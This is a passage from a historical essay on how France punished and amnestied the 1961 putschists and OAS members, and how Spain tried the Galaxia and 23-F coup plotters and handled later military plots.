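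Algeria had already been independent for seven weeks, so the attack could not have kept it French. At his trial Bastien-Thiry presented the attack as a just act against a tyrant who had abandoned the settlers and the Algerians loyal to France. It ended up helping de Gaulle, who soon proposed that voters elect the president directly, arguing partly that any successor would need the authority. He won an October referendum on the proposal with 62% of the vote.

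A few plotters kept trying to kill de Gaulle. The police uncovered a plan to assassinate him at the École militaire in Paris in February 1963, and a bomb meant for him at Mont Faron, near Toulon, failed in August 1964. The Archives du Var, the local departmental archive, dates the definitive end of OAS activity to 1965.

### Did punishment cause the terrorism?

The punishments arguably provoked more violence. As fugitives, Salan and Jouhaud could expect long prison terms at best, and from July 1961 they faced death sentences, so they had little reason to stop. The purge also put trained, angry men out of work, and some of them joined the OAS.

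In the summer of 1961 the fugitives still had something to lose, because they could have surrendered as Challe had. The killings they ordered afterwards made surrender much more dangerous. In June 1962 a firing squad shot two men for the murder of Gavoury, not for the putsch. A death sentence also doesn't always make a prisoner's side more reckless. That same month Jouhaud, who was awaiting execution, publicly asked the OAS to stop fighting.

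The failure to catch the leaders did more damage. Challe and Zeller played no part in the terrorism because they were in prison, while the men who got away gave scattered groups a famous figurehead and some military organisation. Even so, two more arrests in April 1961 might not have prevented the campaign. The OAS already existed, Susini and Degueldre had joined it before the generals did, and some of the worst indiscriminate killing of 1962 came in the weeks after Salan's arrest.

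The political cause best explains the OAS's violence. In Contretemps' *OAS, racisme et violences ordinaires dans l'Algérie coloniale*, the historian Sylvie Thénault traces the organisation back to earlier settler activism, including the revolt of May 1958 and the barricades of January 1960, and to the everyday violence of colonial rule. The same special courts and penalties applied in Algeria and on the mainland, yet the OAS killed roughly 25 times as many people in Algeria, where nearly a million Europeans expected to lose their homes and the organisation had far more sympathisers.

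Violence fell sharply in the summer of 1962, when the settlers left, even though the courts were as harsh as ever and executions continued. Backlash against punishment does not explain Bastien-Thiry's attempt to kill de Gaulle, since he had taken no part in the putsch and had not been punished beforehand. Severe punishment may have driven some officers to join the OAS, but lenient courts very probably would not have prevented its campaign.

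### Amnesty by instalments

The first amnesties did not cover the putschists. At Évian the FLN's negotiators insisted that Algerian prisoners must be free to vote on independence, so France amnestied them in March 1962. For the sake of balance, as the government put it, a second decree covered soldiers and police who had committed crimes while fighting the FLN. The amnesties then widened over 20 years:

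| Date | What the measure covered |
|---|---|
| March–April 1962 | Algerian nationalists, and the soldiers and police who had fought them, including those who used torture |
| December 1964 | Europeans who had answered FLN violence with their own in Algeria; most putsch and OAS cases left to the president, leaders excluded |
| June 1966 | French helpers of the FLN, police who had tortured OAS suspects, and putschists and OAS members who were already free or had sentences under ten years |
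| July 1968 | Everyone else, including the leaders |
| July 1974 | Return of ranks and decorations, with immediate retirement |
| December 1982 | Higher pensions for people dismissed over the war, and the generals' return to the reserve |

Human rights campaigners objected at once to the amnesty for torture, which ended the inquiry into Maurice Audin, a young communist mathematician who had disappeared after paratroopers arrested him in Algiers in 1957. The April extension also blocked prosecutions of the police who had killed demonstrators in Paris, including at Charonne.

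De Gaulle himself decided when to grant clemency to OAS members and the putschists. He used a pardon for named people that also had the legal effect of an amnesty (Bouchet and Gacon, *Traces de la guerre d'Algérie*, 1995). Of the 3,662 people amnestied by 1968, about a third were covered by a presidential decree rather than by the general terms of a law. He usually signed these pardons at Christmas, Easter or the July national holiday.

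Most of parliament wanted a faster amnesty than the government did. Members proposed 23 amnesty bills between March 1962 and April 1966, but the government refused to schedule any of them. It put forward its own bills and made parliament accept or reject each one whole. In November 1967 the National Assembly sent one back by 254 votes to 189 because it didn't go far enough. Centrists asked why the state had forgiven the FLN's killings but not those of the other side. Only the Communists consistently opposed an amnesty for the leaders.

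Jean Foyer, the justice minister, answered in 1964 that amnesty was for people who had allowed themselves to be forgotten, and that some of the convicts were still preaching hatred. This was a reasonable test, since the bomb at Mont Faron had failed only four months earlier. But the government also had elections in mind. The 1964 law came just before the municipal and presidential elections of 1965, and the 1966 law before the parliamentary elections of March 1967.

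People outside parliament had taken up the prisoners' cause. In September 1963 about 20,000 people walked in procession through Chartres to ask for an amnesty, led by the widows of two marshals and the wife of a third. Clemency weakened this peaceful backlash. As ordinary members went free, many of the former settlers lost interest in the campaign, which was now mainly about the leaders and increasingly served the far right.

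The officers left prison roughly in order of responsibility, starting with the least responsible. Major Saint Marc and General Bigot received pardons at Christmas 1965, Zeller in July 1966 and Challe that December. Jouhaud followed in December 1967. Challe had served less than six years of his 15-year sentence, and Jouhaud was free less than six years after being sentenced to death.

Salan was freed because of the upheaval of May 1968. According to a popular story, de Gaulle flew to Baden-Baden to see General Massu, who commanded the French forces in Germany, and promised to free Salan in return for the army's support. Bouchet and Gacon think this unlikely and find it more plausible that the Gaullists made the promise to Jean-Louis Tixier-Vignancour, Salan's lawyer and the far right's presidential candidate in 1965, who could bring them votes in the June elections. Tixier-Vignancour later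 wrote that he had demanded pardons before the first round as proof of good faith. De Gaulle granted them on 12 June, eleven days before the vote, and Salan left prison after serving six years of a life sentence. The surviving Petit-Clamart gunmen were freed the same month.

De Gaulle freed the OAS's followers first and kept its leaders in prison until 1968, when the organization had been inactive for three years and they had no followers left. Releasing them was therefore much less risky than the German amnesties of the 1920s.

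### The law of 1982

By 1974 the convicts had recovered their liberty, ranks and medals. They still had a grievance about their pensions and, for the generals, their status. A French general who reaches the age limit normally moves to a reserve called the "second section", from which the minister can recall him in wartime. The 1974 law instead retired the putschist generals outright, which counts as a disciplinary penalty for a general.

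François Mitterrand promised to settle the matter while campaigning for the presidency in April 1981, and his government presented a bill in September 1982. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois Constitutionnelles* (Rudloff, 1982), a report for a Senate committee, put the number of people who had lost public posts over the Algerian War at about 2,000, including 482 soldiers and 750 police officers and similar staff. The bill also helped people who had resigned in protest at torture or had lost their posts for supporting Algerian independence.

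The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1982), the record of the debate, gives the example of a captain whom the army had struck off at 30, after ten years' service. His pension would rise from 27,000 francs a year to 69,000, but he would first have to pay, in instalments, 110,000 francs in missed contributions. The government would not rebuild careers completely, because that would have treated rebels just as favourably as officers who had stayed loyal.

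Rudloff counted seven generals who would return to the reserve, while the historian Éric Duhamel counted eight. They would gain no money from it, but they caused almost all the controversy. After the government presented its case, Pierre Joxe, the leader of the Socialist deputies, asked for a break to consult his colleagues. His father had signed the Évian accords, and many of the deputies had entered politics to oppose the Algerian War. Two days later, 266 of the 286 Socialists voted to exclude the generals.

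Rudloff reports that the law's critics argued mainly from deterrence: people might conclude that they could take up arms against the state and later get their old positions back unchanged. This prediction was weak, because a colonel planning a coup would hardly be swayed by the prospect of a better pension 21 years after losing. The objection was stronger as a matter of justice. The law did nothing for the families of many OAS victims, and Rudloff's committee wanted the injured to have the same pension rights as the people who had injured them.

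Mitterrand's motives were mixed. He talked of national unity, but municipal elections were also due in March 1983, and many former settlers voted in the south. Foyer, now in opposition, told the Assembly that the bill's only purpose was to win their votes. In the volume edited by Bouchet and Gacon, Duhamel adds a more personal reason, which is that restoring the generals let Mitterrand repeat, as president, an old charge against de Gaulle. Mitterrand had testified for Salan in 1962 and had always held that de Gaulle, who came to power through the revolt of 1958, had shown the generals the way.

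The government finally used article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes without a vote unless the Assembly brings down the government. The Socialists were unwilling to do that, and the law, which covered the generals, took effect in December. A later Sénat report found that officials had failed to apply much of it. According to another Sénat report, Communist senators were still calling the law a scandalous rehabilitation in the early 1990s.

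### Why there was no further coup

No group of French officers has attempted a coup since April 1961. The 1961 purge is one possible reason, but it did not remove everyone who sympathised with the rebels. According to the Marxists Internet Archive, 200 captains at a camp in eastern France booed a colonel off the stage on 2 June 1961 for praising the failure of the putsch. Most of them presumably kept serving, and they did not rebel when Algeria became independent a year later.

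They may have feared the courts, or they may have seen that a second attempt would fail for the same reason as the first. Conscripts and most commanders had refused to follow Challe, who was far more respected than anyone still free to lead. Country Studies' *Algeria* notes that the putsch had discredited the army, which stayed out of politics for the rest of the war.

French officers had intervened in politics in 1958, 1960 and 1961, each time because they feared that Paris would give up Algeria. Algerian independence in July 1962 removed that motive. De Gaulle also changed the forces' role by shrinking the army and spending heavily on nuclear weapons, and the first nuclear bombers entered service in 1964. This gave ambitious officers new careers, but it came too late to explain why the army stayed quiet in 1962.

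The end of the war and the purge came so close together that it is impossible to separate their effects using France's history alone. Two later events show how much had changed. In May 1968, strikes and riots nearly brought down the government, and no commander tried to exploit the crisis, though it was a better opportunity than any in 1961. In 1981, Mitterrand brought four Communists into his government, and the army obeyed them. By then, most of the officers the 1961 trials could have deterred had retired.

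## Spain 1978–1983: from seven months to thirty years

Spain became a democracy with most of General Francisco Franco's officers still in their posts. Franco had won the civil war of 1936–1939 and ruled until his death in November 1975. King Juan Carlos and his prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, then dismantled the dictatorship by legal means. Many officers felt betrayed when Suárez legalised the Communist Party in April 1977. They also blamed the government for failing to stop ETA, an armed group fighting for Basque independence. Muñoz Bolaños's *Operación Galaxia* reports that ETA killed 64 people in 1978 and 93 in 1980, most of them soldiers or police.

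### Operation Galaxia

Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero belonged to the Civil Guard, a police force with military ranks and discipline. He thought the army was too divided to organise a coup but discontented enough to follow one. In the autumn of 1978 he and Ricardo Sáenz de Ynestrillas, an army captain serving in the Armed Police, planned to seize the Moncloa Palace, the prime minister's residence, during a cabinet meeting on 17 November. Tejero would bring roughly a hundred guards who were due at shooting practice. Ynestrillas hoped to occupy key points in Madrid with 1,200 men from a police academy. The king would be in Mexico, and the referendum on the new constitution was less than three weeks off.

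On 11 November, Tejero and Ynestrillas discussed their coup plan with three other officers in Madrid's Galaxia café, which gave the operation its name. One of the three told his commander on 15 November, and the government arrested both men before they could act.

A court martial tried them on 7 May 1980. The three officers from the café had described the plan to investigators but denied in court that it existed, which surprised the prosecutor. The judges sentenced Tejero to seven months and a day and Ynestrillas to six months and a day. Their judgment also said that terrorist attacks on the forces had deeply worried both men, a passage that Muñoz Bolaños thinks almost justified the plot. General José Juste, who presided, commanded the Brunete armoured division near Madrid, which the next plotters tried to bring into the capital.

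General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain general (regional army commander) of Madrid, refused to confirm the sentences because he found them too mild. He asked the Supreme Council of Military Justice, the highest military court, to give Tejero a year and eight months. The military prosecutor wanted one month less, according to the 1980 press report *El 2 de julio, Consejo de Guerra de la «Operación Galaxia»*. The Council rejected both requests in July. Muñoz Bolaños writes that it added a month to each sentence, probably to spare Quintana embarrassment. However, *La «Operación Galaxia», de la tentativa a la realización*, a newspaper article of 24 February 1981, reports that it upheld the original terms. Quintana explained himself in a letter to other captains general, and some of them reproached him harshly in reply.

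Tejero had already spent longer in custody, the last part of it at home, than either version of his sentence required. He also stayed in the Civil Guard, because only a prison term of more than three years automatically expelled an officer, according to *Los recursos ante el Tribunal Supremo* (1982), a newspaper guide to the later case.

Javier Calderón and Florentino Ruiz Platero, whom Muñoz Bolaños cites, speculated that a longer sentence would have prevented the coup attempt of February 1981 because Tejero would still have been in prison. The sentences under discussion at the review were too short for that. Twenty months from his arrest in November 1978 would have ended in July 1980. Only a term of more than 27 months would have held him until February 1981, and even that would not have expelled him from the force.

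Tejero began looking for allies before the Council had ruled. Muñoz Bolaños (2016) recounts that on 30 May 1980 General Carlos Iniesta Cano, a friend of Tejero's, met Jaime Milans del Bosch, the captain general of Valencia. Iniesta told Milans that Tejero meant to seize the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. Milans said he would act only if the king ordered it, but in mid-June he sent his aide, Lieutenant Colonel Pedro Mas Oliver, to find out whether Tejero was serious. Tejero seems not to have much feared the Council, which could still have lengthened his sentence.

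### The assault on Congress and the surrender agreement

On 23 February 1981 Tejero and armed civil guards stormed the chamber while the deputies were voting on Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo as Suárez's successor. They held the cabinet and the deputies for more than 17 hours in the coup attempt Spaniards call 23-F. Colonel Miguel Manchado, who ran the Civil Guard's motor depot, had provided Tejero with men, weapons and vehicles.

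In Valencia, Milans sent tanks into the streets and declared a state of emergency. General Alfonso Armada, the deputy chief of the army staff and once the king's tutor, offered to join the king at the Zarzuela Palace but was turned down. Around midnight he went to Congress and proposed to lead a government himself, but Tejero rejected the plan. The king condemned the coup on television in the early hours of 24 February, and Milans withdrew his tanks.

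Tejero still had his hostages, so the authorities negotiated, as officials of the intelligence service, the Cesid, had recommended. Their log, Cesid (2026), lists loudspeakers outside the building, discussions of an agreed way out, and preparations for a surrender. It appeared 45 years after the event, in the same month that the government noted in the official gazette, BOE (2026), that some information on the coup was still secret.

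The negotiators wrote the terms on the bonnet of a vehicle, so the agreement became known as the *pacto del capó*, or bonnet pact. Tejero took full responsibility and agreed to surrender at a Civil Guard barracks, away from photographers. Camilo Menéndez, a navy captain who had joined the occupiers out of comradeship with Tejero, received the same terms, except that he would surrender at the navy ministry. The joint chiefs of staff accepted both men's conditions, according to a press report from the time, *«Ríndete, papá, te han dejado solo», le dijo su hija*.

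The agreement also protected the lower ranks, although accounts differ on where it drew the line. The journalist Andreu Farràs, quoted in Ara's *If we condemn them all, we will be left without an army* (2026), says it exempted men below the rank of lieutenant from trial. *El incidente con Gutiérrez Mellado no aumenta las penas*, a newspaper report on the final judgment, says it also cleared the lieutenants because they had obeyed orders. General José Aramburu Topete, the director of the Civil Guard, denied having agreed to the terms. The officer who wrote them down testified that Aramburu had agreed, and the court martial believed the officer, according to Gutiérrez in *Epílogo y controversias*.

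Jaime Miralles, a lawyer, argued in Diario 16's *La ocasión perdida* (1982) that any such agreement was void because the authorities had consented under duress and nobody may lawfully promise impunity to kidnappers. He added that citizens had a right not to be policed by men who had betrayed them with state-issued weapons. The legal argument is strong, but a government that followed it would find it harder to persuade the next hostage-takers to surrender.

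About 200 civil guards took part in the assault, and prosecutors never charged most of them, partly because of the agreement. Most of the guards also said that they had only obeyed orders, and many may have known very little. Captain José Luis Abad had told his lieutenants that they were going to form a protective cordon at Congress. Ara also quotes a recollection that the defence minister, Alberto Oliart, said Spain would have no army left if it condemned everyone.

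Some senior officers escaped trial too. Manchado later complained that nobody had prosecuted generals and colonels who, he said, had done exactly what he did. A prosecutor took him to mean the Brunete division officers who had ordered or carried out the occupation of state television and radio stations. The prosecutor replied that those operations had been radically different in nature, scope and motive, as the Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 379/1984, de 27 de junio de 1984* (1984) records. Miralles, however, thought the evidence heard at the trial required charges against more soldiers and civilians.

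The surrender terms nevertheless protected the right people better than the amnesty promises Lüttwitz had heard in Berlin in 1920. Tejero secured privacy for himself and impunity for his subordinates, but he still had to stand trial.

### The Campamento trial

The case went to the Supreme Council of Military Justice, which had confirmed Tejero's light sentence less than two years earlier. The trial opened on 19 February 1982 at the Army Geographic Service in the Campamento district of Madrid. Moldes (2026), in *Tejero, Milans and Armada, the coup plotters confronted in the 23-F trial*, counts 33 defendants, 17 judges, 69 witnesses and 26 defence lawyers. The only civilian defendant was Juan García Carrés, a former leader of Franco's official trade unions.

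The defendants could hardly deny that guards had occupied Congress or that tanks had patrolled Valencia, but they denied that this was rebellion. Their lawyers relied mainly on two defences, necessity and obedience. Under the first, they argued that terrorism and separatism had put Spain in such danger that officers had to act. Under the second, they argued that the accused had followed their superiors, and ultimately the king. The two defences were hard to reconcile, because an officer who broke the law to save his country had chosen to do so rather than simply obeyed orders.

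Milans said Armada had assured the plotters that the king knew about the plot. He testified that when the king telephoned, he thought the king had backed down and withdrew the tanks. Colonel José Ignacio San Martín, the Brunete division's chief of staff, asked the judges how it could be rebellion to act on what he believed were royal orders and then obey the real ones once he knew them.

His argument was weaker for the leaders, because they had disobeyed the king's actual orders. At the later appeal hearing, the prosecutor Cándido Conde recalled that Tejero had told the king's secretary he took orders only from Milans. Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada, who had brought troops to join Tejero, had refused a royal message to leave Congress. Milans had long resisted the king's telephoned orders to withdraw his troops and cancel his edict. *23-F* (Urbano, 1983), an admiring newspaper column about Conde's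 speech, reports Conde's conclusion that some of the rebels had at most expected the king to accept what they had done.

Armada denied any part in the coup and said he had gone to Congress only to free the hostages. Tejero and Milans both named him as one of its organisers. The defendants gave their lawyers ceramic plates signed by all of them except Armada and the two Cesid officers on trial, Major José Luis Cortina and Captain Vicente Gómez Iglesias. The leaders at Campamento sat in the same courtroom and accused one another, whereas witnesses at Leipzig in 1921 had been able to blame leaders who had fled. These accusations gave the prosecution valuable evidence against Armada, but the men who made them had good reason to shift the blame.

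The judges struggled to keep order. Some defendants refused to attend in protest at newspaper reports, and the court withdrew the accreditation of Diario 16's editor. Another time, defendants walked out against the presiding judge's orders because witnesses had called them kidnappers. Urbano complained that for months the judges had stayed silent while the accused and their lawyers attacked the government, parliament and the king.

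General Federico Gómez de Salazar took over as presiding judge late in the trial, when his predecessor fell ill. As captain general of Madrid in 1978, he had taken Tejero's first statement about Operation Galaxia. On the last day, 24 May, Milans told the court he would do it again in the same circumstances. Tejero declared his contempt for the commanders who had not joined the coup, and his relatives applauded. Gómez de Salazar expelled him and more than twenty spectators from the courtroom, as ABC's *Tejero insultó a los mandos militares que no secundaron el 23-F* (1982) reported.

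### The sentences of June 1982

On 3 June the court sentenced Milans and Tejero to 30 years each for military rebellion. It acquitted 11 defendants, gave eight others two years or less, and gave the remaining 12 between three and six years, with Armada receiving six. Ara's 2026 summary wrongly lists initial sentences of between three and six years for Armada, Tejero and Milans. Newspapers from the following days confirm the two 30-year terms.

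Armada's sentence differed from the other two because the judges classified his conduct differently. Under the military code, the leaders of an armed rising against the constitutional order faced up to 30 years. The judges found that Armada had only conspired, meaning he had agreed to a rebellion but had not helped carry it out.

The acquittals of the Civil Guard lieutenants caused the most anger, because the politicians they had held hostage had seen what they did. The judges accepted that the lieutenants' acts were criminal but excused them, mainly because they had obeyed orders. Gutiérrez objected that the court had treated very different men alike. Lieutenant Manuel Boza Carranco had repeatedly told his captain of his doubts during the night, which under military regulations relieved him of responsibility. A video showed other lieutenants manhandling General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado,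 the deputy prime minister, but the court had refused to admit it as evidence.

Officers sentenced to more than three years also lost their careers. The judgment expelled ten of the 32 military defendants and left the other 22 in the forces. Captain Abad was expelled with a sentence of three years and one day, while Gómez Iglesias received exactly three years and stayed. By this measure, the court martial incapacitated the plotters less than its two longest sentences suggest.

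The judges also proposed that the government cut the 30-year terms to 20. Milans and Tejero formally refused the reduction, according to Ya's *Milans y Tejero renuncian a la conmutación de sus condenas* (1982).

Nine judges voted for the judgment, and seven, led by Gómez de Salazar, voted against it because they thought it too soft. Diario 16's *Dos consejeros de Justicia Militar arrestados por ofensas al presidente* (1982) describes how the court met again on 17 June to decide whether to move the convicted men to house arrest. Gómez de Salazar excluded two members of the majority because they had reached retirement age. The remaining 14 judges split evenly, and his casting vote kept the prisoners in jail. Two judges spoke to him so disrespectfully that he placed them under house arrest, one for eight days and the other for fourteen. If the two older judges had retired a few weeks earlier,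 his casting vote might have blocked the lenient judgment.

### How a civilian court could review the case

The Supreme Council of Military Justice decided Tejero's case in July 1980, and its decision was final. On 6 November 1980, less than four months before the assault on Congress, parliament passed Organic Law 9/1980. The law allowed appeals from the Council's first-instance judgments to the criminal chamber of the Supreme Court, whose judges were civilians.

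The appeal was a *recurso de casación*, which corrects errors of law or serious faults of procedure and normally leaves the trial court's findings of fact alone. Defendants could appeal only if their prison terms exceeded three years, while the prosecutor could appeal in every case, including acquittals. Menéndez, who had received one year, therefore could not appeal his conviction, but the prosecutor could ask for a longer sentence.

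The government could not itself appeal, but the defence minister, Alberto Oliart, could instruct the prosecutor to do so. On 4 June, the day after the verdict, the cabinet decided that he should. Oliart admitted that ministers had disagreed at first but said that the final decision was unanimous, according to *El Gobierno recurre la sentencia del Consejo Supremo de Justicia Militar*, a newspaper report of his press conference.

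*El Gobierno recurre contra algunas calificaciones de la sentencia del 23-F* prints the cabinet's statement in full. The cabinet accepted the 30-year sentences but objected to how the judges had classified other defendants' conduct, and particularly to their reasoning that some of the accused had acted under due obedience until the king spoke in public. It answered that the forces owed obedience to the government and parliament, which were both inside the building and being openly disobeyed. It also said that it did not intend to reduce the sentences of Milans and Tejero, and announced a bill to reform military justice.

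The appeal was risky because the government was challenging military judges over a coup that many officers sympathised with. Oliart, who had an obvious interest in saying so, insisted that there was no tension between civilian and military authority and that the units had accepted the judgment calmly. But the appeal route already existed, so the government did not have to create a court or change the rules for these defendants, as de Gaulle had done in 1961. Officers could resent the appeal, but they could not fairly accuse Calvo-Sotelo of hand-picking the judges.

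### The prosecutor's case

The prosecutor appealed on twenty grounds, which the press summarised in *Recurso del ministerio fiscal contra la sentencia del 23-F* (October 1982). The central one was that there had been a single rebellion, which was complete as soon as armed men rose. The prosecutor argued that everyone who had agreed to the plan and taken on a part in it was guilty of the completed crime, however small the part and whether or not he managed to carry it out.

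On this reasoning, Armada was more than a conspirator. He had tried to reach the Zarzuela Palace, where the plotters expected him to be, and had then tried to become head of the government. Other people had stopped him without his changing his mind. The prosecutor said much the same about General Luis Torres Rojas, who had come to Madrid to help bring out the Brunete division and had gone back to his post in La Coruña that day. He argued that Torres Rojas deserved no credit for repentance, because he had left after being ordered to and seeing that the plan had failed.

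The prosecutor also attacked the sentence reductions the court martial had granted for patriotic motives. He argued that a patriotic motive must rest on feelings that all Spaniards share, and that the judges had to prove it like any other fact. The facts they had found pointed to ambition, since the coup was supposed to make Armada prime minister and Milans head of the joint chiefs of staff. Under his test, Jagow and Hitler would not have received the credit for patriotism that German judges gave them.

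He argued that the lieutenants, whose profession was to catch criminals, could recognise that they were committing a crime. The military code no longer excused obedience to manifestly illegal orders, particularly those against the constitution. The defence of obedience was somewhat plausible for the first minutes, when lieutenants expecting to protect Congress could have been confused, but it was much harder to believe after they had spent a night guarding captive ministers.

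The Supreme Court heard the appeal in April 1983. The defence maintained that a rebellion could have only one leader, so Conde had to explain how it could have three. He reminded the court that several generals had jointly led the 1936 rising against the republic before choosing one of themselves, Franco, as their chief.

### The judgment of 22 April 1983

The Supreme Court convicted 30 of the 33 defendants, compared with 22 at the court martial, and raised Armada's sentence from six years to 30. It also doubled or nearly doubled the terms of most of the better-known officers below the three leaders.

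| Defendant | Court martial, June 1982 | Supreme Court, April 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Milans del Bosch | 30 years | 30 years |
| Tejero | 30 years | 30 years |
| Armada | 6 years | 30 years |
| Torres Rojas | 6 years | 12 years |
| Pardo Zancada | 6 years | 12 years |
| San Martín | 6 years | 10 years |
| Ibáñez Inglés, Milans's deputy chief of staff | 5 years | 10 years |
| Manchado | 6 years | 8 years |
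| Mas Oliver | 3 years | 6 years |
| Gómez Iglesias | 3 years | 6 years |
| Eight Civil Guard lieutenants | Acquitted | 1 year (one of them 2 years) |

The new sentences for Mas Oliver and Gómez Iglesias exceeded the three-year threshold, so at least two more officers lost their careers. The court upheld the acquittals of Cortina, for lack of conclusive evidence, and of two captains who had withdrawn from the rebellion in time.

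The judges rejected both main defences, finding that no emergency had justified the rising and that no superior had ordered it. They described Milans as the rebellion's military head and Armada as its political head. They said Armada had played a double game. If the coup succeeded, he would be prime minister, and if it failed, he would be the benefactor who had offered the rebels a plane out of the country.

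The lieutenants' punishment was a compromise, whether or not the judges intended one. The press report on their case noted that the judgment did not mention the surrender agreement. The judgment established that obeying Tejero had been a crime, which mattered for any officer who might receive such an order in future. But sentences of one or two years kept the lieutenants out of prison and in the Civil Guard, so they received most of what Tejero had bargained for. Ara attributes their short sentences to the agreement. Urbano noticed that one prosecutor attacked the lieutenants harshly at the start of the hearing, but that Conde, another prosecutor, passed over them lightly in his closing speech. She credited the defence lawyers with softening the prosecution.

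The judges did not increase the sentences for the manhandling of Gutiérrez Mellado either. They observed that rebels cannot normally be expected to be courteous, even in a bloodless rebellion.

### Armada's complaint to the Constitutional Court

Armada took his case to the Constitutional Court, which protects fundamental rights but does not retry criminal cases. He argued that the Supreme Court had claimed to accept the court martial's findings of fact but had then added new ones that made him a leader of the rebellion. He said this had denied him a fair defence and the presumption of innocence.

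Some of Armada's examples had substance. The court martial had found that Milans said Armada was directing everything, not that Armada was in fact doing so. Armada also objected to the Supreme Court's statement that he had meant to read out a list of ministers in Congress, because he said the original findings mentioned no such list. His superiors had authorised him to make offers in a personal capacity, and he described his visit as an attempt to free the hostages. The theory that he played a double game is hard to disprove, since a rescuer and a careful plotter would both have offered Tejero a plane.

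Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 332/1984, de 6 de junio de 1984* (1984) nevertheless rejected the complaint without a full hearing. The judges held that an appeal court may not change the proven facts but has to interpret them, and that it may infer a defendant's intentions from the conduct of the whole group. They would intervene only if the inferences were unreasonable or the appeal court had introduced new facts that could affect how the crime was classified, and they found neither.

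They also rejected the claim that he had been unable to defend himself. From the beginning, the prosecution had accused him of leading the rebellion, so he had known the charge and answered it in both courts. They held that circumstantial evidence and the testimony of co-defendants could overcome the presumption of innocence, and that the criminal courts should decide how much weight to give such evidence.

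The Constitutional Court's answer on Armada's right to defend himself is more convincing than its answer on the facts. He had every opportunity to contest the charge. But the court that increased his sentence fivefold took the facts from the earlier trial, and the decisive question was what he had intended when he offered to go to the Zarzuela and later walked into Congress. The military judges who had watched him testify had disagreed about the sentence, and no later court re-examined his intentions.

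## Spain after the verdicts: later plots, army reform and early release

Four months after the court martial gave Milans and Tejero 30 years each, the authorities arrested three officers who were planning another coup. Their group had taken no part in 23-F, so the trial had left it intact. In *Militares y civiles*, Muñoz Bolaños calls its members the "technicians" because they came from the intelligence services.

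### The coup planned for 27 October 1982

Alberto Oliart, the defence minister, described the investigation to deputies on 11 October (Congreso de los Diputados, 1982). The intelligence services had missed the preparations for 23-F and had watched suspects more closely since then. They guessed that the next attempt would come around a general election. When the government called an early election for 28 October, the suspects began meeting more often. Investigators learned that the coup was planned for before polling day, but not exactly when. They could keep watching to identify more plotters, or arrest the few they already had evidence against.

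On 1 October, Colonels Luis Muñoz Gutiérrez and Jesús Crespo Cuspinera had a long talk with Milans at the artillery academy where the army was holding him. That night Muñoz Gutiérrez set out for a town near Madrid with a document case, and the investigators decided not to wait. They detained him, Crespo and Crespo's brother José, a lieutenant colonel, and searched their homes.

Under the plan they found, small groups would seize likely opponents at home before dawn on 27 October and occupy government buildings, party offices and the media. A lieutenant general would take over the Madrid military region, declare a state of war and assume command of all the armed forces. Artillery would be positioned to shell the royal palace and the prime minister's residence. These plotters meant to replace the generals first, whereas Tejero had captured the politicians and hoped the generals would follow.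 Oliart noted that the plotters weren't counting on any complete army unit and seemed to accept that officers would fight one another.

The evidence was unusually good for a conspiracy, a crime that consists of little more than an agreement. Even so, Oliart admitted that each man's papers would have meant almost nothing without the others'. *Trial of Spanish colonels starts* (1984), a Reuters report in The Press, says that the prosecution relied entirely on the seized documents. Muñoz Gutiérrez admitted drawing up the plans but said he had done it "just for fun", as a tactical exercise like planning an invasion of Portugal. That is hard to believe, because the papers listed dangerous journalists and described a violent terrorist attack as an ideal justification for the coup. On 14 April 1984 the court martial sentenced Muñoz Gutiérrez and the Crespo brothers to 12 years and a day each. It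 acquitted a fourth officer, Juan Fernández Hidalgo.

Arresting the leaders early probably let others escape. According to The Press's *Spanish judge charges* (1982), Alfonso Guerra, the Socialists' deputy leader, said some 200 officers were involved and demanded that the authorities detain them all. Guerra made the claim during an election campaign, and nobody has proved his figure. Oliart agreed that the three leaders were not alone but said he lacked the evidence to charge anyone else.

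Deputies were also angry about the visit to Milans. One said it had lasted up to four hours and complained that such visits were turning military prisons into centres of conspiracy. Milans no longer commanded tanks, but officers who wanted his support could still reach him in prison.

### The alleged bomb plot of 1985

The Socialists won the election by a landslide, and their leader, Felipe González, became prime minister. The next known plot was against him, his ministers, the royal family and the joint chiefs of staff, who were all due to attend the Armed Forces Day parade in A Coruña on 2 June 1985. The Irish Times' *Plot to kill Spanish king alleged*, which summarises a 1997 story in El País, reports that the plotters planned to put a 100-kilogram bomb in a tunnel under the stands and blame ETA. Muñoz Bolaños explains that they hoped to create a power vacuum that the army would fill.

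He names two majors, Ricardo Sáenz de Ynestrillas and Ignacio Gasca Quintín, as the plot's designers. They told Milans about it in prison in December 1984, and he left the room without a word. But Gasca was working for the Cesid, the intelligence service. In March 1985 the service let Ynestrillas know that it knew all his plans, and the plot ended. No one stood trial. People close to the government later explained that the plotters were few and under surveillance, that Spain was about to join the European Community, and that a trial would have given the far right new martyrs.

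The evidence for this plot is therefore much weaker than for the 1982 one. No judge has tested it, and the public heard nothing of the plot until 1997. Accounts differ on who took part. Hall (2023) includes José Crespo Cuspinera, who was already in prison for the 1982 plot. Since one of the two designers was an informer, it is impossible to know how far Ynestrillas would have got without him. Muñoz Bolaños thinks the attack never had a chance of happening.

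Ynestrillas had planned Operation Galaxia with Tejero in 1978, received a sentence of about six months and stayed in the army. By 1985 he had risen from captain to major. Dismissal in 1980 would have made it harder for him to meet and recruit serving officers, though it would not have stopped him from plotting. The government again left him in the army in 1985, and ETA murdered him the following year.

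In the last case, Colonel Carlos de Meer travelled to Libya without permission in January 1986 and asked its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, for money to start a newspaper and a far-right party. Prosecutors accused him of preparing a coup with Libyan help. A court martial acquitted him, but on appeal the Supreme Council of Military Justice sentenced him to six months in prison.

### How the government took control of the army

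Narcís Serra, a former mayor of Barcelona, was González's defence minister until 1991. In a lecture printed in Aracil and Segura's *Memòria de la Transició a Espanya i a Catalunya* (2002), Serra recalled that many democratic politicians had thought that controlling the army meant watching every general and colonel. He wanted to change the institution so that individual officers' opinions mattered less.

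He began with the chain of command. Under a 1980 law, the joint chiefs of staff were collectively the highest military command below the king, while the defence minister managed budgets and administration. A January 1984 law reduced the joint chiefs to advisers. The prime minister now directed the armed forces, normally through the defence minister, and a single chief of the defence staff served under both.

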